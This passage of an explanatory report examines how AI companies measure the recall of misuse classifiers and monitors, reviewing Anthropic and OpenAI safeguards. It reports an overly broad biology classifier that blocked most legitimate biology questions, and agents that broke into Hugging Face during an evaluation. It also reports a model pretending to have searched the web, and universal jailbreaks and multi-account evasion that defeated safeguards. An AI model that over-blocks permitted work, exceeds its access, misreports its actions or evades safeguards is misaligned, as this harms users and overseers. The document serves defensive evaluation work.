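Labeling mistakes would spoil the result even if the company could afford the work. Suppose reviewers wrongly marked one harmless exchange in 100,000 as dangerous. A billion labels would then include 10,000 mistaken positives and 100 real ones. A classifier with 90% recall would appear to have about 1% if it flagged the mislabeled exchanges no more often than other harmless ones.

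A language model could do the labeling much faster. A billion labels would cost $1 million at the tenth of a cent per exchange assumed earlier. But the company would then measure how often the classifier agrees with that model, and a disguised request that both labeled harmless would count as a correct negative.

OpenAI did something similar for the biology topic classifier it described in July 2025. It chose a threshold that gave at least 95% recall on examples representative of production traffic, which had synthetic labels for whether they were about biology. The published recall of 96.0% therefore partly reflects OpenAI's choice of target. The precision of 73.7% is more informative because it measures how much unrelated material OpenAI had to accept to reach that target.

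### Sampling what the classifier did not flag

Lawyers have a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit must search a huge collection of documents and hand over the relevant ones. To find out how many the search missed, they use an elusion test. The law firm Sidley describes a special master's decision that defines the test as a review of random documents from the "null set". This set contains the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers had judged irrelevant. The sample usually has 1,000 to 2,400 documents. Recall follows from the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant, called the elusion rate:

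recall = items found ÷ (items found + elusion rate × size of null set)

A decision published by FindLaw describes a dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL in which a sample of 2,397 documents from the null set, the documents the search did not return, contained two relevant ones. The null set apparently had 590,706 documents. If so, the search missed about 490 relevant documents, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,800. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many relevant documents the search found.

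The same test fails for catastrophic requests. Suppose reviewers at the invented service read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of unflagged exchanges could still be dangerous, which is 30,000 misses a day. The service receives only ten dangerous exchanges a day, so the classifier could still be missing all of them. To show that it misses no more than one a day, reviewers would have to read about 300 million unflagged exchanges and find none dangerous, which would take the ten of them more than 800 years.

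The elusion test is useful for more common harms. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.09% of randomly sampled content, which would be 90,000 exchanges a day in the invented service. If the classifier caught 85,500 of them and a sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges contained none, recall would be at least 85,500 ÷ 115,500, or 74%. A company could use the test on these harms to check whether its methods for building classifiers work on real users.

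ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that an elusion sample can also make recall look too high. It recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already judged relevant, because some will have been misjudged, which inflates the number found.

The effect could be large for a safety classifier, because reviewers have so many false flags to judge. Suppose the invented service's classifier catches five of the ten dangerous exchanges, and reviewers wrongly confirm 50 false flags. Even if the company knew the classifier had missed five, it would calculate a recall of 55 ÷ 60, or 92%, when the true figure is 50%.

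### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find many more misses by concentrating on suspicious exchanges and then correcting for having done so. The company sorts unflagged traffic into bands by score and labels a larger share of the high-scoring bands. Each positive that reviewers find then receives a weight equal to one divided by its chance of being selected:

estimated misses = Σ 1 ÷ *π*ᵢ

The sum is over the positives found, and *π*ᵢ is the probability of selecting exchange *i*. If reviewers read one exchange in 250 from a band, each positive they find there counts as 250.

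Suppose the invented service stores 100 days of traffic containing 1,000 dangerous exchanges. The classifier flagged 950 of them and missed 50. A slower, stronger model scores every exchange the classifier did not flag, and reviewers label 100,000 of them.

| Score band | Unflagged exchanges | Labeled | Weight | Misses in the band | Misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
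| Middle | 10 million | 40,000 | 250 | 8 | 0.03 |
| Low | 9.985 billion | 10,000 | About 1 million | 2 | 0.000002 |

The reviewers would typically find about 20 misses in the high band and none in the others. They would estimate 20 × 2 = 40 misses and a recall of 950 ÷ 990, or 96%, which is close to the true 95%. A simple random sample of the same size would contain 0.0005 misses on average, so sampling by score finds about 40,000 times as many.

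Now suppose the same traffic also contains 450 disguised requests that both the classifier and the stronger model rate as harmless. They all fall in the low band, and true recall drops to 950 ÷ 1,450, or 66%. The reviewers would almost certainly still find about 20 misses in the high band and none elsewhere, so they would again report 96%.

About one in 2,200 such studies would happen to sample one of the low-scoring misses. Its weight would raise the estimated number of misses to about a million and lower the estimated recall to 0.1%. The estimated number of misses is correct on average, but nearly every individual study would greatly overestimate recall.

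A confidence interval for each band would show the problem, because finding nothing among 10,000 exchanges in the low band is compatible with about 3 million misses there. The company has measured recall only on dangerous requests that at least one of its models rates as suspicious.

This is a form of importance sampling, which means sampling some items more often than they naturally occur and weighting the results to compensate. In Marchant and Rubinstein's adaptive version, reviewers label items in batches. After each batch, the method updates its estimate of how likely each item is to be positive and uses it to choose the next batch. The recall estimate is the total weight of the flagged positives divided by the total weight of all positives found.

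The adaptive method did as well as or better than the alternatives in six of seven test cases. But it uses the labels it receives to decide what to sample next, so it is unlikely to shift its sampling toward a kind of dangerous request that has never appeared in a batch.

### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many dangerous requests two detectors have both missed:

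estimated total = (cases found by the first × cases found by the second) ÷ cases found by both

Suppose that over a few days a classifier finds eight dangerous requests, a separate team of investigators finds six, and five are on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 5 = 9.6. The two lists contain nine different requests, so an estimated 0.6 are on neither list. The classifier's estimated recall is 8 ÷ 9.6, or 83%.

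The calculation uses the investigators' six cases as a test set, and the classifier caught five of them. This measures recall on real requests without searching all the traffic. But with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 36% to nearly 100%.

The formula also assumes that the detectors succeed and fail independently. Suppose there were ten more requests so well disguised that neither the classifier nor the investigators could recognize them. The two lists would be unchanged and the estimated recall would still be 83%, but the true recall would be about 8 ÷ 19.6, or 41%. Detectors that tend to miss the same requests make recall look too high. If they specialize in different kinds of request, they will find few cases in common, and the estimate can be too low.

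Two classifiers from the same company are likely to share blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues' probe would be a better second detector than another separate classifier, because its scores were less closely correlated with the first classifier's. But they trained the probe on the same exchanges, using labels from another of their classifiers. The probe and the classifiers could all have trouble recognizing a kind of request missing from those exchanges.

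Investigations that start from account records, tips or police inquiries would be more independent, as long as the classifier's own flags didn't prompt them. A flag prompted Anthropic's chikungunya investigation, for example, so treating that case as an independent find would automatically count as a success for the classifier. As with the contractor sweep, the company would also have to count people or projects instead of exchanges.

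### Sending test requests into live traffic

In blind seeding, a company sends test requests through the public service without telling the people who operate the safeguards. Because it knows how many positives it added, it can calculate recall on them directly. Red teamers ran something close to a blind test when they unknowingly tested Anthropic's nuclear classifier, but no counts were published.

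Seeding tests every step between a request and the company's response to it. Suppose a company sends 300 test requests over a month. The classifier flags 285, or 95%, and reviewers recognize 228 of those as dangerous. Recall for the whole process is:

(285 ÷ 300) × (228 ÷ 285) = 76%

The 95% interval runs from 71% to 80%. An ordinary test of the classifier would have revealed only the 95%.

Seeding can also expose faults such as the one that left Anthropic's contractor platforms without biological classifiers. A classifier that catches 95% of test requests has a one in 8,000 chance of missing three in a row, so three missed seeds on one platform would have strongly suggested a fault.

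However, seeding measures recall only on the kinds of request that the company's staff think of. A new test account also lacks the history that might expose a real attacker, so seeding may understate what account-level checks would catch.

Models may easily recognize test requests as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to distinguish records of standard AI evaluations from real ChatGPT conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of the evaluation records as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. It seemed to base many of its judgments on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

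Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also took real conversations with identifying details removed and had a model write only the next reply. The model classified these as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. A company could similarly make its seeds more realistic by adding a dangerous request to the end of a real, harmless conversation on the same subject.

The number of seeds matters too. Ten a day would double the number of dangerous exchanges in the invented service, and 100 a day might keep reviewers more alert than they would be with real cases alone. The company has to record every seed and remove it from later counts, or the seeds will inflate its estimate of the base rate. The seeded questions should have answers that are safe to reveal, as in Anthropic's bug bounty.

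### Extrapolating from the tail

Another approach is to measure how close the tested requests came to succeeding, and use this to predict what will happen with many more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to models' harmful replies. A model's reply to the same prompt varies, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance *p* the elicitation probability, and convert it to a score:

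*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

For the riskiest prompts, they expect the score to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts:

log(1 ÷ *n*) = *a* × *ψ*(*n*) + *b*

Here *ψ*(*n*) is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a test and extend the line. The formula implies that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

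Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If *p* is that chance, −log *p* has fallen by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful answer.

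To check their forecasts, the researchers had a helpful-only model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small sets of prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability in larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

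These forecasts concern a model's replies, but a company could apply the same method to the model and classifier together. For each dangerous request, the company would estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer and the classifier lets it through.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as in the original test. That range covers the hypothetical service, which receives only about 3,650 dangerous requests a year. A bigger problem is that the method assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. A line fitted to 1,000 synthetic requests therefore predicts only what would happen with 100,000 more from the same generator.

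### Making rare failures common

Estimating a very small elicitation probability by brute force takes many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by sampling from a version of the model that they have altered to give harmful answers more often. They weight each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one:

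estimate = (1 ÷ *k*) × Σ [*p*(reply) ÷ *q*(reply)] × *h*(reply)

In this formula, *k* is the number of replies, *p* and *q* are a reply's probabilities under the original and altered models, and *h* is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

Tests that try each request only once can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when Angell and colleagues took its single most likely reply. After 10,000 replies to each request, it had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

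Wording mattered just as much. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% when another model reworded the request without attempting a jailbreak.

A test of a complete system should therefore include several wordings of each dangerous request and several replies to each wording. Generating the wordings can be difficult for the most important subjects. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to paraphrase their requests because it refused less often than other models, but it still refused four biosecurity requests, which they had to leave out.

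Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much smaller probabilities, down to one in a billion. They adjusted the model's weights to make a chosen event more common, while limiting how far the weights changed the model's behavior from the original. For one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could check.

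These methods can fail in the same way as sampling by score. Suppose a harmful reply can take two forms. The original model produces the first form in one of every million replies and the second in nine of every million. The altered model produces the first form in half of its replies and the second in only one of every billion. A thousand samples from the altered model would almost certainly include the first form but not the second, giving an estimate of about one in a million, a tenth of the true value. If the second form did appear once, its weight would be 9,000 and the estimated probability would be about 9, which is impossible. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage and monitor the weights during training for signs of it.

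Other methods search for rare failures by varying the prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes one that learns which kinds of input cause the most errors, samples those more heavily and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This avoids much of the testing when errors cluster in recognizable kinds of input.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Each stage generates variations on the most extreme cases from the one before. If each of four stages keeps the most extreme 10% of its cases, and 30% of the final samples show the target behavior, the estimated probability of that behavior is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or three in 100,000. The method needs no access to a model's internal workings and worked with as few as 200 queries.

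Eshra and colleagues tested for replies that waste computing power by running too long or repeating themselves, and generated the prompts from random numbers. They state that the results are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. To adapt the method to safety classifiers, researchers would have to search for dangerous requests with lower and lower scores and check that the requests were still dangerous.

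Williams and colleagues start from real conversations, which makes the prompts more realistic but leaves too few rare events. They treated about 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they could detect a new kind of misbehavior by the model. This rate, which is also the rule-of-three limit for 100,000 clean conversations, is 300 times the invented service's base rate. They acknowledge that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million, and suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this. They add that even this would not be enough if a new model had abilities that older conversations do not bring out.

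Williams and colleagues also found that their testing setup could distort the results. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Differences between the simulation and the production system seemed to account for most of the error. If a company tests a classifier outside its production system, the measured recall could differ from the recall in production for the same reason.

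### What a recall report must state

A recall figure is hard to interpret without the following information.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Source of the positives | Recall on synthetic requests, red-team attacks and real cases can differ greatly, as can recall on easy and hard examples |
| Number of positives, and of people who wrote them | Thousands of exchanges from a few people may contain little independent evidence |
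| Confidence interval | A measured recall of 95% may be compatible with 90% or 97% |
| Threshold, and how the company chose it | Any classifier can reach 100% recall by flagging everything |
| Flag rate on real traffic at that threshold | A flag rate from a different threshold or a public dataset does not show what this recall costs |
| Results by subgroup | A high average can hide poor recall on one subject, language or kind of disguise |

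OpenAI's July 2025 results for its reasoning monitor show why the source of the positives matters. The test included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The earlier version would by definition score zero on those, so the test is not a fair comparison of the two versions. Including them also probably makes the new monitor's recall of 83.8% lower than its recall on more typical dangerous requests. OpenAI explained how it built the test set but did not give its size or a confidence interval alongside the result.

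Subgroups need their own confidence intervals because they are small. If a test contains 20 dangerous requests in Arabic and the classifier catches all of them, its recall in Arabic could still be as low as about 85%.

A complete report for the invented service could be short. It might state that 60 specialists who had not seen the training data wrote 400 dangerous requests, and that the classifier flagged 372 of them, or 93%. The 95% interval would be 90% to 95% if the requests were independent, and about 88% to 96% if requests from the same specialist had a correlation of 0.3.

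The report would add that the company had set the threshold beforehand, using only harmless traffic, and that the classifier flagged 0.05% of all exchanges at that threshold during the previous month. It would also show separately that the classifier caught 98% of the 250 open requests and 85% of the 150 disguised ones. If most real attackers disguise their requests, the 85% is the better guide. The report would have to state that the company does not know the classifier's recall on real traffic.

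## What deployed classifiers show and how to keep one working

A company that doesn't know its classifier's recall on real traffic can compensate by blocking many more requests than it believes are dangerous. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's classifier sent almost every biology question to Opus 5, a weaker model, until the company introduced a narrower version on August 7.

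### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic had concluded from its tests that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they couldn't get elsewhere. It could release the model with a very broad classifier, or hold the whole model back for weeks or months while refining a narrower one. The broad classifier gave users in other fields immediate access but burdened people with biology questions.

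Many of those people were not biologists. The August update made a large difference to clinicians and to people who wanted to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology. Before then, they had still been getting answers from Opus 5, so a patient asking about a cholesterol test probably lost little. Researchers lost more, because a stronger model helps most with the hardest problems. Anthropic said it had known the launch would frustrate legitimate biology users, and invited more feedback.

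Anthropic describes the excess blocking as a safety margin. The company blocks harmful and dual-use biology requests, plus a margin of very probably harmless ones next to them on the scale from harmless to harmful. If the classifier scores a dangerous request slightly too low, the request still falls within the margin and goes to the weaker model. At launch, the margin covered nearly all of biology.

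Raising the threshold would have narrowed the margin but caught fewer dangerous requests, so Anthropic improved the classifier instead. It added detailed descriptions of harmless uses to the constitution, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related switches to Opus 5 by about 85%.

That percentage can't show whether protection stayed the same. Suppose the old classifier switched 10,000 harmless requests and 10 dangerous ones, and the new one switches 1,500 harmless requests. The total falls by about 85% whether the new classifier catches all 10 dangerous requests or only five. Anthropic published no recall figure with the update, either for test requests or for real attackers.

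Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design gained least, which the average also hides. Fable 5 still hands over questions in these fields, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These questions are difficult to classify because legitimate work can involve dangerous materials. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's approach is to verify these researchers' identities and give them separate access.

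### OpenAI's published results

OpenAI has published several measurements of its deployed monitors. The earliest is a recall of 83.8% for the reasoning monitor, reported in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

For the same launch, 16 red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked an early version of the whole system. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, including 25 in which they thought the model had been too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each, the company either patched the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The testing organization FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, which let attacks get past some layers of defense but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure.

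GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, provides better evidence that a separate classifier is worth having. OpenAI found that persistent experts could get the model itself to give prohibited biological help, but the classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks. At launch, the system blocked every severe biological jailbreak that OpenAI had verified in these tests. OpenAI doesn't report the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate recall or a confidence interval. It had also used the findings to check its safeguards before launch, so the result covers known attacks, which are easier to block than new ones.

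For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also tested the system on six tasks based on possible future threats, in which an expert uses AI to develop something new. Early recall on the red teamers' key prompts was 93.5%. This figure comes from a first set of scenarios, which OpenAI says it is still expanding, and the company has no real cases of this kind to test on.

SecureBio, an outside organization, ran its BioTIER benchmark on GPT-6 Astra with safeguards in place. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so mistaken refusals became nearly five times as common. The remaining 17.1% of the requests SecureBio marked for refusal were not all dangerous failures. SecureBio had noted in its earlier test that answers differed substantially in risk, and OpenAI may disagree with SecureBio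 about which requests the model should refuse.

SecureBio also tested the next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a benchmark of requests for help in evading screening. Every version with production safeguards refused these requests throughout the assessment (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

| Model | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Recall of the reasoning monitor on difficult biology examples | 83.8% |
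| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Response of the safeguards to expert biological jailbreaks | Blocked all verified severe cases, number not given |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Recall of the two-stage monitor on difficult examples | 94.8% for biology, 80.6% for cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Refusals by the model and its safeguards on BioTIER | 82.9% of requests marked for refusal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Refusals by the model and its safeguards on one screening-evasion benchmark | Refused throughout |

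These results come from different tests, and some include the model's own refusals, so they don't form a trend. None of them measures recall on real attackers, because they come from test prompts. The same is true of the error rates that Google DeepMind published for its cyberattack probes.

### Government tests of the safeguards

Before the launch of ChatGPT agent, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found seven universal attacks that broke OpenAI's safeguards in four rounds of testing on biological risk, and OpenAI patched all seven.

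In 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and says the system blocked the severe jailbreaks from its other external tests. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check the final setup, and there is no government confirmation that the final version stopped AISI's attack.

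AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbroken model still performed well on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than the few hours AISI's testers took. The testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy, and they learned immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. But an outsider needs to succeed only once and can then share the method with others.

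OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks on a hacking benchmark when the best attack was used, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. The safeguards reduced this to 10.0% at first and to zero after further changes. The zero applies only to that attack, and AISI's results suggest that experts can find others even after a very large automated search.

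Results for GPT-6 Astra were better. Four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack both to get around the policies and to leave the model capable enough to be useful. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). The company added defenses against these jailbreaks before continuing its tests.

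### One message or a whole account

A recall figure usually describes a single decision, but an attacker may make many requests. Suppose someone sends 14 dangerous requests, and the classifier has a 95% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. Then:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

chance that the classifier flags none of them = 0.05¹⁴, or about 6 in 10 billion billion

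This classifier is dangerously weak if a single answer could enable a catastrophe, but almost perfect if the attacker needs many answers and the company acts on the first flag. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards rely on the attacker needing many answers, and OpenAI says it is less concerned about one reply getting past one layer.

Retrying would make such a person very visible. Someone who needed 30 answers and retried each request until it got through would average 20 attempts per answer, or 600 requests in total, of which 570 would be flagged.

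The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, and they rarely are, because an attacker can reuse a disguise that works. The table shows three ways a classifier could average 95% recall on 14 requests per attacker.

| How recall varies between attackers | At least one request gets through | The classifier never flags the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| It is 95% for everyone | 51% | Practically never |
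| It is 99% for 95.5% of attackers and 10% for the rest | 17% | 1% |
| It is 100% for 95% of attackers and zero for the rest | 5% | 5% |

When misses are concentrated among a few attackers, fewer attackers get anything through, but those who do are much less likely to be noticed. In the last row, 5% of attackers could ask as many questions as they liked. Those attackers would also be the most skilled, and so perhaps the most likely to succeed with a weapon.

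OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest that its checks on prompts and replies also tend to miss the same examples. On cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% for prompts, 79.8% for replies and 80.6% overall. Suppose all three figures come from the same examples, and an example counts as caught if either check flags it. Independent checks would then have caught 94.9% (1 − 0.251 × 0.202). On the same assumptions, the reply check caught only 23% of the examples that the prompt check missed. For biology, independent checks would have caught 98.7%, but actual recall was 94.8%.

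OpenAI trains the language model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated. It also focuses on universal jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns and finding a new jailbreak for each would take a great deal of work. AISI's jailbreaks are troubling because they kept working through long tasks, and when that happens, multiplying the chances of failure no longer makes sense.

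Test results could account for repeated attempts. For the GPT-6 Astra model without its classifiers, OpenAI reports performance against an attacker who gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it stays safe in all of them. A company could do the same for the complete system by reporting how many useful answers each test attacker obtained before account review stopped them.

### What account review adds

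Account review looks for a pattern in a user's activity, such as repeated flags. Suppose the invented service's 100 million daily exchanges come from 5 million people who each send 20 a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, an ordinary user would average 0.3 false flags a month. About a quarter of users would get at least one, which is far too many to investigate. If false flags were independent, only about 80 of the 5 million would get five or more in a month.

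Specialists would get many more false flags. If 500 of the users were virologists, and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of their exchanges, each would receive about 30 false flags a month. Practically all 500 would cross the five-flag line. The reviewers would have a manageable list of about 580 people, but virologists doing their jobs would outnumber the other innocent users on it by six to one.

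An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts. Someone with 570 flags would need 143 accounts to stay below five flags on each. But someone whose disguise worked half the time would get 30 answers in 60 attempts, and could spread the 30 flags over eight accounts. OpenAI includes the use of multiple accounts in its threat model and tries to detect people who return after a ban. The opposite problem arises when a business serves many people through one account. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

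Instead of banning a suspicious account, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, block more of its requests or ask the user to apply for verified access. Under GPT-6 Astra's stricter rules for higher-risk accounts, most dual-use cybersecurity requests are refused, and the monitors read more context. It is reasonable to take such measures on weaker evidence than a ban would require, because they harm an innocent user less.

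Before ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI tested its enforcement process with two days of red-team traffic. All the active red teamers reached the high-risk review queue, and staff banned their accounts. The result is encouraging because the test covered the human decisions as well as the classifier. But if the red teamers were the 16 biosafety experts, catching all of them would still be compatible with missing up to 17% of similar people. Real attackers also have more reason to be careful.

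Account review is less useful against fast attacks. If a biological project takes weeks, reviewers have time to interrupt it, but an AI agent could finish much of a cyberattack within hours, before anyone reads the account's history. Automatic blocking therefore matters more for cybersecurity, but OpenAI's measured recall is lower there than for biology.

OpenAI argues that users are unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge from individually harmless answers. It cites an experiment in which people with no background in biology took one-hour quizzes on making two biological agents, using either ChatGPT agent or ordinary resources such as search engines. Average scores were 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it for one biological agent, and 36.9% and 37.8% for the other. The researchers designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but a smaller effect could still matter.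 An hour-long quiz is also weak evidence about a project that OpenAI expects to take weeks or months.

### Verified access

Verification provides information about the person asking that is not in the text of a dual-use question. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research accepts organizations after checking each one and its intended use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a model the company evaluated on medicinal chemistry and genomics.

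Such access made a large difference in OpenAI's cybersecurity program. Under standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a software flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue, a setting for approved defenders, it completed 92% of them, and its completion rate on authorized attack exercises rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. It fully completed only 3.5% of the tasks in a test of arbitrary cyber requests, many of which were outside the program's purpose.

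These figures also show that the standard model is nearly useless for proof-of-concept work by defenders without approval. Advisers to OpenAI had recommended keeping many kinds of vulnerability research generally available when researchers work on their own systems, open-source software or laboratory setups. A classifier may be unable to confirm that a system belongs to the user, so the company must either trust the user's claim or require verification.

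Verified access also makes account review easier. If 450 of the invented service's 500 virologists joined a program with suitable rules, the monthly list of suspicious accounts would fall from about 580 to 130. The company could then investigate each remaining account more carefully or lower the number of flags that triggers a review.

But verification only establishes identity, and a verified user may still have harmful aims or lose control of an account. OpenAI therefore continues to monitor approved users and block the most dangerous help, and it requires individuals to turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue. A biology program limited to organizations also excludes independent researchers. All five of Anthropic's published biological cases involved working scientists, so a laboratory job cannot be enough to qualify.

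### Updating the classifier without losing protection

Every change to a classifier, a policy or the language model can reopen an old weakness. A regression test runs the new version on requests that earlier versions handled correctly. If the new version catches all 300 in a set of independent dangerous requests that the old version caught, the company can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of such requests. The company should also compare the two versions on new requests, because developers who keep using the same 300 may fit the classifier to them.

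OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on known jailbreaks and systematic variations of them and found no material regressions, but when it searched for entirely new jailbreak methods, it found some.

A company should test each layer of its safeguards separately, as well as the complete system. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and found that one version rarely refused its screening-evasion requests when the biological classifiers were off. Earlier models had refused such requests without the classifiers. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The model launched on November 17. A test of the complete system would have missed the fault, because the classifiers were catching everything the model should have refused.

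The number of unsafe replies a classifier has to catch also depends on the language model. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, GPT-5.5 responded unsafely to 4.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.7%, and GPT-6 Astra to 0.2%. At the same recall, a classifier would miss 36% more unsafe replies from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5.

A more capable model may also require a different boundary between allowed and restricted requests. OpenAI extended its cybersecurity restrictions for GPT-5.5 because the model was better than earlier ones at finding flaws at scale and combining them into attacks. A question that an older model could answer safely may need a closer check when a new model can complete the whole task. Classifiers that read internal activations need retraining for a new model even if the boundary stays the same, because the same activation pattern can mean something different in another model.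 OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model that uses them.

A company needs a routine for handling attacks that get through. OpenAI looks for reports on social media, accepts them through a bug bounty and searches biology-related traffic for jailbreaks. A team then reproduces the attack, confirms that the monitors missed it, patches the system and updates the tests that later versions have to pass.

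### Drift, appeals and gaps in coverage

Changes in the world can cause false flags even when the classifier stays the same, as news from the Middle East did with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. To find out why flags have increased, a company has to count the conversations about the subject as well as the flags. If both have doubled, people are discussing the subject more. If only the flags have doubled, either the conversations have changed or the classifier is making more mistakes. Reviewers can read a sample to find out which, and the developer can add harmless examples to the next training set.

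Appeals are another source of harmless examples, especially from specialists whose problems don't show up in averages. A company should record the outcomes by profession, language and subject, because a small group may be receiving most of the mistaken blocks. Appeals reveal almost nothing about misses, since users who get a dangerous answer have no reason to complain. Retraining on every sympathetic appeal would also gradually lead the classifier to allow whatever people asked for. Attackers could submit appeals too, so someone with the right expertise should check them before they become training data.

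A good classifier gives no protection on a route where it isn't running, as Anthropic learned from the eleven-month gap on its contractor platforms. OpenAI had a related problem when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that ran without the safeguards OpenAI was using in production. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

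A company deploying a classifier needs a list of every way to reach the model, including the website, APIs, internal tools and contractor platforms, and of which content the classifier receives on each route. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent covers users' messages, calls to outside tools and final replies. Even so, OpenAI warned that a summary of the model's work might briefly show prohibited information before the system blocked the final answer.

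Coverage can differ even within one product. GPT-6 Astra has a separate monitor for unauthorized actions by the model itself. On some programming interfaces, this monitor can't link successive requests into one history or pause the conversation automatically. A misuse monitor that couldn't link requests would check each step of a long project separately and miss any danger that was apparent only when the steps were viewed together.

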